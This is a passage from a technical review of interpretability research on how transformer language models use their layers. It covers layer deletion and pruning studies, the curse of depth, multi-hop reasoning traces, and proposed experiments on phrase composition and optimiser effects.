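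The study also tests a different sense of composition from the one in the location claim. Its tasks include copying a name and choosing a pronoun, and its parts are features at one position, which need not be word meanings. High additivity doesn't show that a model has built a phrase, and low additivity could mean that later layers are still combining the parts or just that the parts interact in some other way. The study's main contribution to the debate is its control, which researchers could adapt for any layer-by-layer intervention.

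### Adjectives, idioms and familiar phrases

The recent test that most closely matches the definition of semantic composition gives some evidence that the middle layers compose meaning. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict what can be inferred from a phrase, such as whether a fake gun is a gun. On two datasets, the probes beat a random baseline across models and layers, and typically did best in intermediate layers. But a probe might learn that "fake" usually blocks an inference without using the noun. This shortcut would be less useful in a test that used new pairs of familiar adjectives and nouns, with adjectives that block the inference for only some nouns.

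Idioms are a useful contrast because the model has to retrieve their meaning rather than compose it. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) replaced the activations at an idiom's tokens with average values, one layer at a time. Replacing them in layers 0 to 3 made literal continuations more likely. The paper concludes that attention in these layers links the idiom's words and the feed-forward parts then retrieve the figurative meaning. It reports that early layers play the same role in several models. Layers 0 to 3 would be the first eighth of a 32-layer model.

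This shows that information from several words can come together well before the middle layers. It doesn't show that ordinary phrases form equally early, since a model could retrieve a stored phrase in early layers and compose a new one later. An experiment that finds phrase meaning in an early layer therefore has to rule out retrieval.

Older results point to early layers too. In Miletić and Schulte im Walde's own study of 280 English noun compounds, layer 1 was the best single layer of BERT for predicting how far a compound's meaning follows from its parts. In their survey, they conclude that lower layers are generally best for such expressions. But predicting whether a phrase is compositional may not require composing its meaning, since a mismatch between the usual meaning of "silver" and a text about policy could reveal that "silver bullet" is figurative.

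Dankers and colleagues (2022) studied idioms in translation models and found a more gradual change. In figurative uses, an idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the surrounding text than in literal uses, and their vectors changed more from one layer to the next. When the researchers removed some of the encoded information, the models went back to translating word by word.

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) found a similar gradient in phrases made of a verb and "up". The more frequent or predictable the phrase, the less the vector for "up" resembled the vector for "up" alone, and the difference grew through the layers. The paper interprets this as a gradual shift from composing phrases to storing them. This assumes that "up" should keep the same vector in a compositional phrase, which is doubtful because a transformer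 has no separate place for phrases, so composing one could also change the vector for "up". The effect of frequency is better evidence for storage than the change in the vector.

Even for joining word pieces, the pattern across layers differs between model families. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the model's own joined representations with simple combinations of the pieces. When the pieces could interact, the match was high in the middle layers of Llama models and better in later layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5. A curve from one model family is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

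### The designs side by side

The controls column matters most for the claim about where composition happens, because a peak at one layer without a suitable control may reflect shared words or the number of layers remaining after it.

| Study | What it controlled or compared | Where the effect was strongest | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ettinger | Shared words within phrase pairs | Varied by model for phrases alone; middle layers for phrases in sentences | Similarity of two-word phrases |
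| Rizwan and colleagues | Distractors with similar wording | Later layers, after a dip at 0.4 to 0.6 | Whether sentences are close when their meanings match |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Random groups and vector length, for words only | No fixed layer; most damage early | Whether one vector can replace a word or phrase |
| Ma and colleagues | Random rotations of the same features | Usually most additive late, as were the rotations | Whether the effects of features add up |
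| *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* | A random baseline | Intermediate layers | Inferences from adjective-noun phrases |
| *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* | Idioms against other expressions | Layers 0 to 3 | Retrieval of stored meanings |
| *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* | Phrases of different frequency and predictability | Grew with depth | Whether "up" keeps its separate representation |

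## Removing, reordering and tracing layers

If a layer composes meanings that later layers need, removing or moving it should harm the model's predictions. Yet most of a language model's predictions stay the same when researchers delete one interior layer or swap two neighbouring ones. Other experiments trace multi-step inferences through the layers, or train models with a different number or arrangement of layers. The results suggest that much of the second half of the stack refines the next-token prediction, but they don't show that semantic composition happens in any particular region.

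### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, changed one layer at a time in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining them afterwards. They either deleted the layer, by letting the residual stream skip it, or swapped it with a neighbour, for example by running layer 13 before layer 12.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy (how often the highest-ranked token is right), except when the changes affected the ends of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The robust "middle" in this study is therefore almost the whole interior of the stack, not just the middle third.

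In the interior, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The way layers add to the stream offers a simple explanation. If $f$ and $g$ are the outputs of two neighbouring layers, the two orders give

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

When each layer changes the stream only slightly, $g(x+f(x))$ is close to $g(x)$, and applying the two layers in either order gives roughly $x + f(x) + g(x)$. Deleting $g$ removes the $g(x)$ term.

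Swapping layers is the better test of composition, because composition can require an order. If layer 12 built "guide dog" and layer 13 used the result to build "guide dog trainer", running layer 13 first would disrupt the second step. The small effect of swaps suggests that neighbouring layers rarely depend on each other this closely when predicting ordinary text. But layer 20 could still depend on layer 12, since swapping layers 12 and 13 leaves both before layer 20.

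### The four-stage account

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and interventions do great damage |
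| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning from context | Probes for word sense do best in intermediate layers, while the next token is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into likely next tokens | Logit-lens predictions approach the final output, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Rule out unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common, and feed-forward outputs grow |

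Some evidence for detokenization comes from individual attention heads. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "circumnavigate" to its last piece. The last piece attended most strongly to the first. The head didn't show this pattern when the last four tokens were unrelated.

The second stage is the most natural place for semantic composition, but the evidence for this stage doesn't test whether the model has built the meaning of a phrase. The probes had to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, which tests whether context has changed the word's representation. Accuracy was also modest, at roughly 50% to 65% across the layers, where guessing would score 50%.

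Avrahamy and colleagues mention the third stage in connection with high vocabulary kurtosis. Lad and colleagues identified "prediction neurons", which strongly promote a small set of tokens, by their high vocabulary kurtosis and positive skew. Suppression neurons also have high kurtosis, but their skew is negative. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and became more common in later layers, until suppression neurons overtook them near the end.

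These neurons probably can't fully explain the median curve in OLMo-2-7B. In GPT-2, prediction and suppression neurons each made up at most a few per cent of a layer, too few to move a median much. Prediction neurons also get their name partly from how the researchers selected them. The logit lens provides separate support, because its predictions begin to approach the final output at about the same depth.

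For the last stage, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Doing this in the second half of the model made the final predictions more confident. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores, which fits the idea that these layers sharpen a prediction.

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may contribute to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In their account, the middle third of the stack contains the end of feature engineering and the beginning of prediction, so a measurement averaged over that third would mix the two stages.

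### Pruning the deeper layers

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the stream at the last token before and after it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

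A block that turns the vector by 18 degrees scores 0.1. The block with the lowest score was removed, and the model was then trained a little further ("healed") so that the remaining layers could adjust to each other.

Removing more layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, until accuracy suddenly fell to the level of guessing. Llama-2 models reached this point with 45% to 55% of their layers removed, Mistral-7B with 35%, Phi-2 with 25% and Qwen models with about 20%. Results were similar on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

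These break points don't coincide with the middle layers. If all the removed layers came from just below the final one, the Llama-2 models would fail when the cut reached a relative depth of 0.45 to 0.55. Phi-2 and Qwen would fail at 0.75 and 0.80, before the cut reached their middle thirds. The removed blocks could lie elsewhere, and some early blocks in Qwen changed the stream unusually little. But in Llama-2-70B, removing the deepest layers below the final one worked almost as well after healing.

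Other measures showed damage much sooner. After healing, the error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with each cut. In Llama-2-70B, scores on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a test of common-sense reasoning (HellaSwag) fell with any amount of pruning. MMLU scores didn't show the same early decline when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues take these results as initial evidence that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and deeper ones for more complex computation.

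This interpretation is almost the opposite of the idea that late layers only polish an answer. The interpretation is plausible for mathematics, but HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which small changes in the probabilities of the endings can change the score. Disrupting the final refinement of a prediction could therefore lower the score without any loss of reasoning.

#### What tolerance of removal can show

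If a model can still do a task without a layer, the layer isn't necessary for that task, but it may have contributed in the intact model. Two layers might do the same job, so that removing either has no effect but removing both causes a failure. Later layers might also compensate for the missing output, which researchers call self-repair. If the model is healed after the removal, part of its ability may come from that extra training. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing mainly repairs the join where layers were removed, because two different ways of choosing layers gave similar results afterwards.

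Severe damage from removing a layer doesn't show that the layer does the most sophisticated processing. A layer can be essential because all later layers depend on its output format. Lad and colleagues found the first layer indispensable in every model they tested, but they conclude that it acts as an extension of the embedding.

A measure of how well a whole model uses its depth also may not identify which layers matter. In an exploratory comparison of eight models, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that those with a lower effective depth relative to their number of layers could lose more layers before their predictions became much worse. But when applied to individual layers, the measure was a worse guide to which ones to remove than a simpler local measure.

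The pruning results rule out only a strong version of the compositional account, in which every middle layer performs an essential step. Under a weaker version, in which several middle layers share the work, a model should have some tolerance for losing one. To distinguish this weaker version from an account with no composition, researchers would have to remove several layers together and compare the effects on phrase meaning and word knowledge.

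### The curse of depth

Deep layers may be easy to remove for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation, in which each layer rescales its input before processing it but adds its output to the original, unscaled stream:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell))$$

If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the stream's expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$ and its typical length is about $\sqrt{L}$ (*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer*, 2025).

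After 4 layers the stream has a length of about 2, and a perpendicular output of length 1 turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the length is about 8, and the same output turns the stream by only 7 degrees. A late layer must write a larger output to have as much influence as an early layer.

The same derivation helps explain why some weight statistics grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the learned gains in the normalisation steps produce the larger outputs, because regularisation holds down the weights. That fits Conjecture's finding that these gains grow with depth in Pythia. Late layers could therefore have larger gains only because it takes a larger output to have the same effect on a longer residual vector.

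Sun and colleagues (2025) coined the name "curse of depth" for the weak contribution of later layers, according to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026). As the residual stream grows, a late layer's output becomes small relative to its input, so the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12 to 32 layers and kept the other design choices the same. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the model's loss rose by more than 10%. The reported share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer one. Their table gives different counts, 12 out of 12 and 18 out of 32, but the share falls there too.

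The larger model still had more useful layers in total and predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 13.47 compared with 13.72, but it had 2.56 times as many parameters. The curse of depth is thus a claim about diminishing returns and doesn't imply that all late layers are useless.

Sparsity may weaken the curse. In this paper it covers anything that reduces how many weights, connections or separate computations take part, including weight decay, long inputs that concentrate attention on a few tokens, shared key weights, and designs that activate only part of the network. In a simplified model, Muhtar and colleagues show that the variance of the stream can grow by at most

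$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\alpha\rho}\right)^{2L}$$

where $\alpha$ limits how much each layer amplifies its input and $\rho$ limits the share of the input's energy that gets through. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 32 layers, reducing $\rho$ from 1 to 0.25 lowers this limit from about 450 to about 23. They describe the calculation as a proxy, since in a real model training shapes the weights and the sparsity together.

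In their experiments, more sparsity went with lower variance and more effective layers. Combining several kinds of sparsity improved a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters by 4.6 points on downstream tasks. This suggests that late layers are weak partly because of design and training choices.

But LayerNorm Scaling, which reduces the stream's growth by multiplying the normalised input to layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, has had mixed results. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not discernibly improve how models used their depth, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The stream's growth is well established, but it is probably not the only reason late layers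 contribute little.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tests whether models solve multi-step problems one step at a time across their layers. In one pass through a transformer, a layer can use only results from lower layers. To calculate $(3+4)\times 2-5$ in steps, a model must add before it multiplies and multiply before it subtracts. If models work this way, problems with more steps should use more layers, and information for the later steps should remain important in higher layers.

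The main experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changed at the same point. Layers just before the middle tended to produce outputs that pointed against the stream, which may erase information, while layers after it tended to strengthen what the stream already contained.

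To see which layers build on others, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer $s$ and measured how much this changed the output of a later layer $\ell$:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the normal stream and $\bar h$ is the stream with layer $s$ skipped. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it but did affect the prediction at the current token. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had little effect on later ones, except for some layers at the very top. The researchers infer that most of these layers refine the current prediction separately and don't compute intermediate results for reuse.

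The depth score summarises this influence in one number. If $e_\ell$ is the effect of layer $\ell$, the score is the average layer number weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 3. The comparison of problems used effects on future tokens. It covered 20 random examples for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. Results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 models were similar.

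In a separate test on an arithmetic problem, Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average at a chosen layer and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens in the calculation stayed about equally important until the middle of the stack, and erasing them after that had little effect. Numbers needed for later steps didn't stay important any deeper in the stack. They conclude that the model wasn't composing the steps. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again showed no sign of useful work on it.

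The erasure test doesn't show when a calculation finishes. A model could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle of the stack and then calculate there, so erasing the original tokens after that point would no longer matter, even if the calculation were unfinished. The skipping experiments make a long calculation in the second half less likely, because layers there depend little on one another, but they don't show the order of the steps inside the first half.

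#### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether extra layers perform new kinds of computation. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues interpret the large model as a stretched version of the small one, with smaller steps.

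The match supports using relative depth to compare models, and it makes a completely new composing stage in the larger model less likely. But both models begin with the same tokens and end by predicting the next one, so we should expect some agreement in layer order even if they differ in between. A linear map can also predict most of a vector while missing a small part that carries the result of a new computation. The comparison covers only one pair of models from the same family.

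Extra depth does seem to help. Across 132 open base models, deeper ones performed better even after the researchers allowed for width. This may be because smaller steps produce a more accurate prediction without creating new intermediate results.

#### Models that behave differently

Qwen 3 32B doesn't fit the general pattern. Its early layers seem to process each position mostly independently, and information from earlier tokens seems to come together only from about layer 40 of 64 (0.63). If this is integration, it starts at the upper edge of the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding activity is mostly in the first half of the layers.

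Training also affects how models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more depth for later calculation steps. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and in models trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. On longer multiplication and division problems, training to predict only the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and a standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic had little effect on how it used its layers.

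Transformers can therefore learn to spread steps that depend on one another over their layers. Ordinary pretraining on text may favor this too weakly for them to learn it, or they may learn so many other computations that the pattern is hard to see.

### Following a bridging fact

A two-hop question gives researchers a specific intermediate result to look for, called the bridge entity. In the question about the Louvre, it is France.

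*Hopping Too Late* (2024) used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another run of the model and has the model generate text from it. The model could usually name the bridge entity from early-layer activations at the end of the phrase describing it. The entity tended to appear in later layers when the model answered the whole question wrongly than when it answered correctly.

The timing matters because a standard transformer doesn't go back to lower layers during a pass. If the bridge, France, appears only in layer 20 and the model can look up capitals only in layers 12 to 18, the bridge appears too late for the lookup. This would explain the pattern in the errors, but harder questions could also cause both late bridges and wrong answers.

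Models trained on multi-hop questions can show a clearer order of hops across layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studied questions with up to four hops. Small classifiers could identify all the bridge entities from the model's activations at the last input token, where chance accuracy was 1%. Interventions showed that the answer relied on earlier hops in shallower layers and later hops in deeper ones. Models need lots of training data to learn this.

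*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar handover using the logit lens. Up to layer 5, the model built up information about the bridge at the first relation in the question. After layer 5, the final answer became more probable at the second relation, though a rising probability is weaker evidence than an intervention.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found exceptions to this order in pretrained models. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject. If the model had worked through the hops one at a time, each bridge should have been readable before the answer that depended on it. The model might have relied on associations between the question and the answer. Or it might have computed the hops in order but represented the bridge in a form that the decoding method missed.

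#### How far the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they test different claims. Finding France before Paris is evidence that the model computes the answer in two ordered steps. The depth score tests whether questions with more steps shift the model's work towards later layers. An 80-layer model could complete several steps within its first 40 layers and use the rest to refine its prediction for every question.

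The depth score could also miss a short extra step. Suppose layers 1 to 40 have equal effects and the others have none, which gives a score of 20.5. If an extra hop used layers 41 to 44 to the same extent, the score would rise only to 22.5. This difference might be hard to see with 20 varied examples in each group. The score also excludes effects on the current prediction, so it can miss a final lookup that affects only that prediction.

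Researchers still disagree about whether pretrained models usually work hop by hop. *Hopping Too Late* supports this view by finding bridge entities in early layers, while *Layer-Order Inversion* and the flat depth scores are evidence against it as a general rule. Hops follow layer order most clearly in models trained on multi-hop tasks, which is consistent with the results from the arithmetic models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch. A reasonable interpretation is that pretrained models chain facts on some questions and take shortcuts on others.

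The tracing studies test for the entity a phrase refers to rather than the phrase's meaning, so none of these results show where semantic composition happens. Even if identifying the entity counted as composition, *Hopping Too Late* wouldn't favour the middle layers, because it finds that the bridge entity is resolved mostly in early layers.

### Changing the architecture

Training models with different shapes avoids some problems of damaging a finished model, because each model can adapt to the layers it has. Petty and colleagues found that deeper models did better than shallower ones of equal size, but most of the gain came from the first few added layers. Scores on several of their tests of compositional generalisation soon levelled off as layers were added.

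Csordás and colleagues overstate this work's result when they cite it as finding that depth doesn't help compositional generalisation. The levelling off suggests that these tests need several successive layers but not a long stack. It doesn't support the idea that composition requires a large middle region. Deeper models may also do well on these tests partly because they predict text better in general.

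*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compared ordinary training with methods that start with a shallow model and add layers during training. In models with 360 million parameters, two such methods gave higher depth scores than ordinary training, except for one method on MQuAKE. Models with the same final depth can therefore distribute work across their layers differently depending on how they were trained, so a middle layer's position alone doesn't determine its function.

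Changing the capacity of particular layers gives a less direct test. In a 2025 result, concentrating feed-forward capacity in the middle 70% of the layers (relative depth 0.15 to 0.85) helped. This suggests that the ends of the stack need less feed-forward capacity, but the gain can't be attributed to the middle third alone because that range also includes about half of the first and last thirds.

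A 2026 result shows that models with narrower middle layers also work, which suggests that the middle may not need the most room. The two results are compatible because a layer can have a narrow stream and still do a lot of feed-forward processing. The 2026 result also isn't strong evidence against composition, since a composed meaning may take up less space than the separate words. To connect either design to composition, researchers would have to test whether moving capacity between layers changes performance on new phrases more than on single words.

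## Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Many findings about the middle layers fit every account of what those layers do. To choose between accounts, researchers need to find observations that the accounts predict differently and write down the predictions before looking at the results.

### Five accounts and their predictions

- **Middle composition:** a model builds the meanings of phrases mostly in its middle layers.
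- **Spread composition:** a model builds them at all depths, either gradually or in different layers for different phrases.
- **Prediction refinement:** each layer slightly improves the next-token prediction, and no layers specialise in composing.
- **Words, then features:** early layers join word pieces, and later layers add more and more general information about the context without building phrases from their parts.
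- **Training and design:** differences in weight statistics between layers come from the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the architecture.

The training-and-design account is only about weights, so it could be true alongside any of the others. The other accounts can also be partly true together. A model could compose phrases early, for example, and then use most of its layers to refine predictions. The table gives the predictions of each account in its pure form, and a dash means no prediction.

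| Observation | Middle composition | Spread composition | Prediction refinement | Words, then features | Training and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes find more general information in middle layers than in early ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Depth at which a noun's state reflects its own modifier and not just nearby words | Mostly the middle third | Spread over the stack | No particular depth | Never reliably | — |
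| Effect of deeper nesting | Finished later, but still in the middle | Finished later, anywhere in the stack | No shift | No shift | — |
| Kurtosis by depth after training on shuffled text | Changes, if kurtosis tracks composition | Changes, if kurtosis tracks composition | May change, because the text is harder to predict | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Kurtosis by depth after a change of optimiser | Stays, if kurtosis tracks composition | Stays, if kurtosis tracks composition | — | — | Changes |

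The probe result in the first row is common in the literature and can't separate the accounts.

### Patching a phrase while holding its words fixed

A good test of phrase meaning needs two sentences with the same words but different meanings:

- Next to the full bin is the empty fridge.
- Next to the empty bin is the full fridge.

The same words precede "fridge" in both sentences, so a summary that ignored word order would be identical for both. Some items should also place the misleading adjective closer to the noun, as in "the empty but usually full fridge". Otherwise a model could succeed by using the nearest adjective.

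The researcher saves the state at "fridge" after a chosen layer, once from a text where the fridge is empty and once from a text where it is full. The model then reads a neutral text, such as "They looked at the fridge and decided to go", with a saved state replacing its own state at "fridge" in every layer. The saved state is then the only source of information about whether the fridge is empty. The model passes if "shopping" is more probable with the state from the empty-fridge text than with the state from the full-fridge text. Chance is 50%, and states saved before the first layer must score exactly that because they are identical.

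A low score in an early layer could mean that the phrase isn't ready, or just that later words can't make use of such an early state. The researcher can separate these by running the same test on single nouns that differ in meaning, such as "wreck" and "yacht". If $A_p$ and $A_w$ are the pass rates for phrases and single words, the readiness of phrases at layer $\ell$ is

$$R(\ell) = \frac{A_p(\ell) - 0.5}{A_w(\ell) - 0.5}$$

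If phrases pass 56% of the time at layer 8 and single words pass 80% of the time, $R$ is 0.2. If the rates at layer 16 are 86% and 90%, $R$ is 0.9, so most of the change happened between layers 8 and 16. Rizwan and colleagues controlled for shared words, Ma and colleagues controlled for the amount of computation left after an intervention, and this test would control for both.

A state could still pass if it held "empty" and "fridge" separately and the model combined them only at later words. A researcher can check for this by training a linear probe to predict whether something needs attention, as a full bin and an empty fridge do but an empty bin and a full fridge don't. If each word made a fixed contribution to the score, the bins would require "full" to score higher than "empty", and the fridges would require the opposite. A linear probe therefore can't succeed on all four phrases unless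 the state contains something that depends on the combination. The test phrases should use nouns that the probe didn't see in training, so that it can't memorise the answers.

A low $R$ at every layer wouldn't distinguish between the accounts, because the model may never compose the phrase, or it may store the meaning across both words instead of at the noun.

### Nesting and layer order

A researcher can test whether transformers finish composing more deeply nested phrases in later layers by recording the first layer at which $R$ reaches 0.8 for "guide dog", "guide dog trainer" and "guide dog trainer school". If these layers are 9, 11 and 13, each added level of nesting takes two more layers. Longer phrases might need more layers just because they are longer, so the test also needs phrases of similar length with less nesting, such as "guide dog and police horse".

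In published work, Baroni and colleagues have come closest to running this test. Besides their main comparison of four clauses joined by "and" or "that", they varied the number of clauses from two to four. But they measured the intrinsic dimension of the representations, which doesn't show when a model has finished working out a sentence. They left to future work how model size affects the pattern and how the pattern develops during training.

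A clear delay for each added level would be good evidence for composition in steps. Finding no delay would be weaker evidence against composition, because a model need not compose one level at a time. Csordás and colleagues found that depth of processing didn't increase with problem complexity, so phrases may well show no delay.

### Training on shuffled text

If kurtosis in the middle layers reflects composition, it should change when the training text no longer has phrases to compose. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, ran the classic version of this experiment, although they weren't studying kurtosis. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model similar to BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order. In other versions they kept some runs of two, three or four words together. A further control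 drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur together. They trained three seeds for each kind of text. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.)

| Training text | Recognising paraphrases, after fine-tuning on normal text | Subject–verb agreement, without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5% | 91.2% |
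| Shuffled, with some four-word runs kept | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Fully shuffled within sentences | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 58.6% | 65.4% |

The PAWS paraphrase test is supposed to require word order, but models pretrained on fully shuffled text scored within five points of the normal ones. They had probably learned much of the word order they needed during fine-tuning, because scores dropped when the fine-tuning text was shuffled too. Without fine-tuning, the shuffled models were much worse than the normal ones at choosing a verb that agreed with its subject. A test of whether shuffling has prevented composition should therefore avoid fine-tuning.

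Sinha and colleagues also repeated the probing tasks that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had used to argue for surface, syntactic and semantic tiers. The normal model beat every shuffled model on only one of the five semantic tasks, the one involving clauses that had swapped places. This seriously weakens the case for treating success on those tasks as evidence of composition. But the probes read only the final layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether shuffling changes what the middle layers do.

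How the researcher shuffles the text matters too. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) points out that shuffling before the tokenizer splits words keeps the pieces of each word together. Some information about order survives even shuffling after tokenization. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, attributes this to correlations between sentence length and how common the tokens are. Shuffling whole words is better for testing phrases, because the model can still learn to join word pieces.

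If a kurtosis peak survives in models that can't distinguish the two fridges, the peak doesn't depend on composing such phrases. If it disappears, the loss of composition is only one possible explanation, because shuffled text is also harder to predict and contains fewer familiar expressions. Keeping short runs of words together when shuffling would help, because it would preserve many phrases while destroying the order of the larger sentence.

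### Changing the optimiser

Comparing public models can't isolate the effect of the optimiser. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring models on one index, and every optimiser their developers disclosed was a variant of Adam or Muon. These models also differ in data, size and design.

Adam and Muon differ enough for a useful experiment. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Muon takes steps of nearly equal size in all the singular directions of a matrix (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Switching from Adam to Muon could therefore change both the weight spectrum and element-wise kurtosis. Training with Muon usually still uses Adam for the embeddings, so if a model reuses its embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, Adam would still influence vocabulary kurtosis.

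The optimizer has to be changed at the start of training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) fine-tuned models on eight tasks with either Adam or Muon, using a method that adds only small updates to the existing weights. The kurtosis of the weights differed by less than 0.0001 between the two, but this is little evidence of what would have happened if the models had been trained with Muon from the beginning.

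*From Attention to Activation* (2024) trained GPT-2 models from scratch with different optimisers. Activation kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related method RMSProp, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. (A Gaussian would score 3 if these figures use the definition of kurtosis that doesn't subtract 3.) But the model trained with plain gradient descent also predicted text worst, so its kurtosis could be low partly because it learned less.

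Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *Beyond Outliers*. They trained models of the same architecture with six optimisers, at sizes from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters (4 to 25 layers). In their compression tests, they compared models at a prediction loss that every optimiser could reach. They also tried eight learning rates for most sizes. Higher rates produced larger activation outliers with every optimiser, so a study that compared optimisers at badly chosen rates could mistake the effect of the learning rate for that of the optimiser.

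Models with the same loss can still differ internally. When Vlassis and colleagues rounded the weights and layer inputs of their 760-million-parameter models to 4 bits, the model trained with the Shampoo optimiser averaged 59.3% on three benchmarks, while the one trained with SOAP averaged 46.2%. Researchers studying kurtosis therefore have to repeat the phrase tests for each optimiser, even if the losses match.

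*S2D* (2026) argues for a strong form of the training-and-design account, in which a matrix's main singular directions carry meaning but their extreme sizes are mostly by-products of optimisation. It cites experiments on activations and reports that suppressing extreme sizes raised one vision-language model's accuracy by 1.2%. This result suggests that the extremes aren't needed for good performance, but it doesn't show why a weight statistic would be higher in one layer than in another.

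Architecture needs a separate control because changing it can alter both the overall level of activation kurtosis and its pattern across depth. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a redesigned model whose activation kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline. It also reports much larger activation outliers in later layers. When He and colleagues removed the standard normalisation layers from a model, activation kurtosis fell most in the earlier layers. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training prevents extreme activations but changes the optimiser, the normalisation and the embedding together, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the optimiser's contribution still has to be separated from the rest.

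### How much models vary between seeds

A peak in one trained model could be an accident of its random starting weights or the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best public resource for checking this. It adds nine new training runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each run's random seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so these runs can't separate the two causes.

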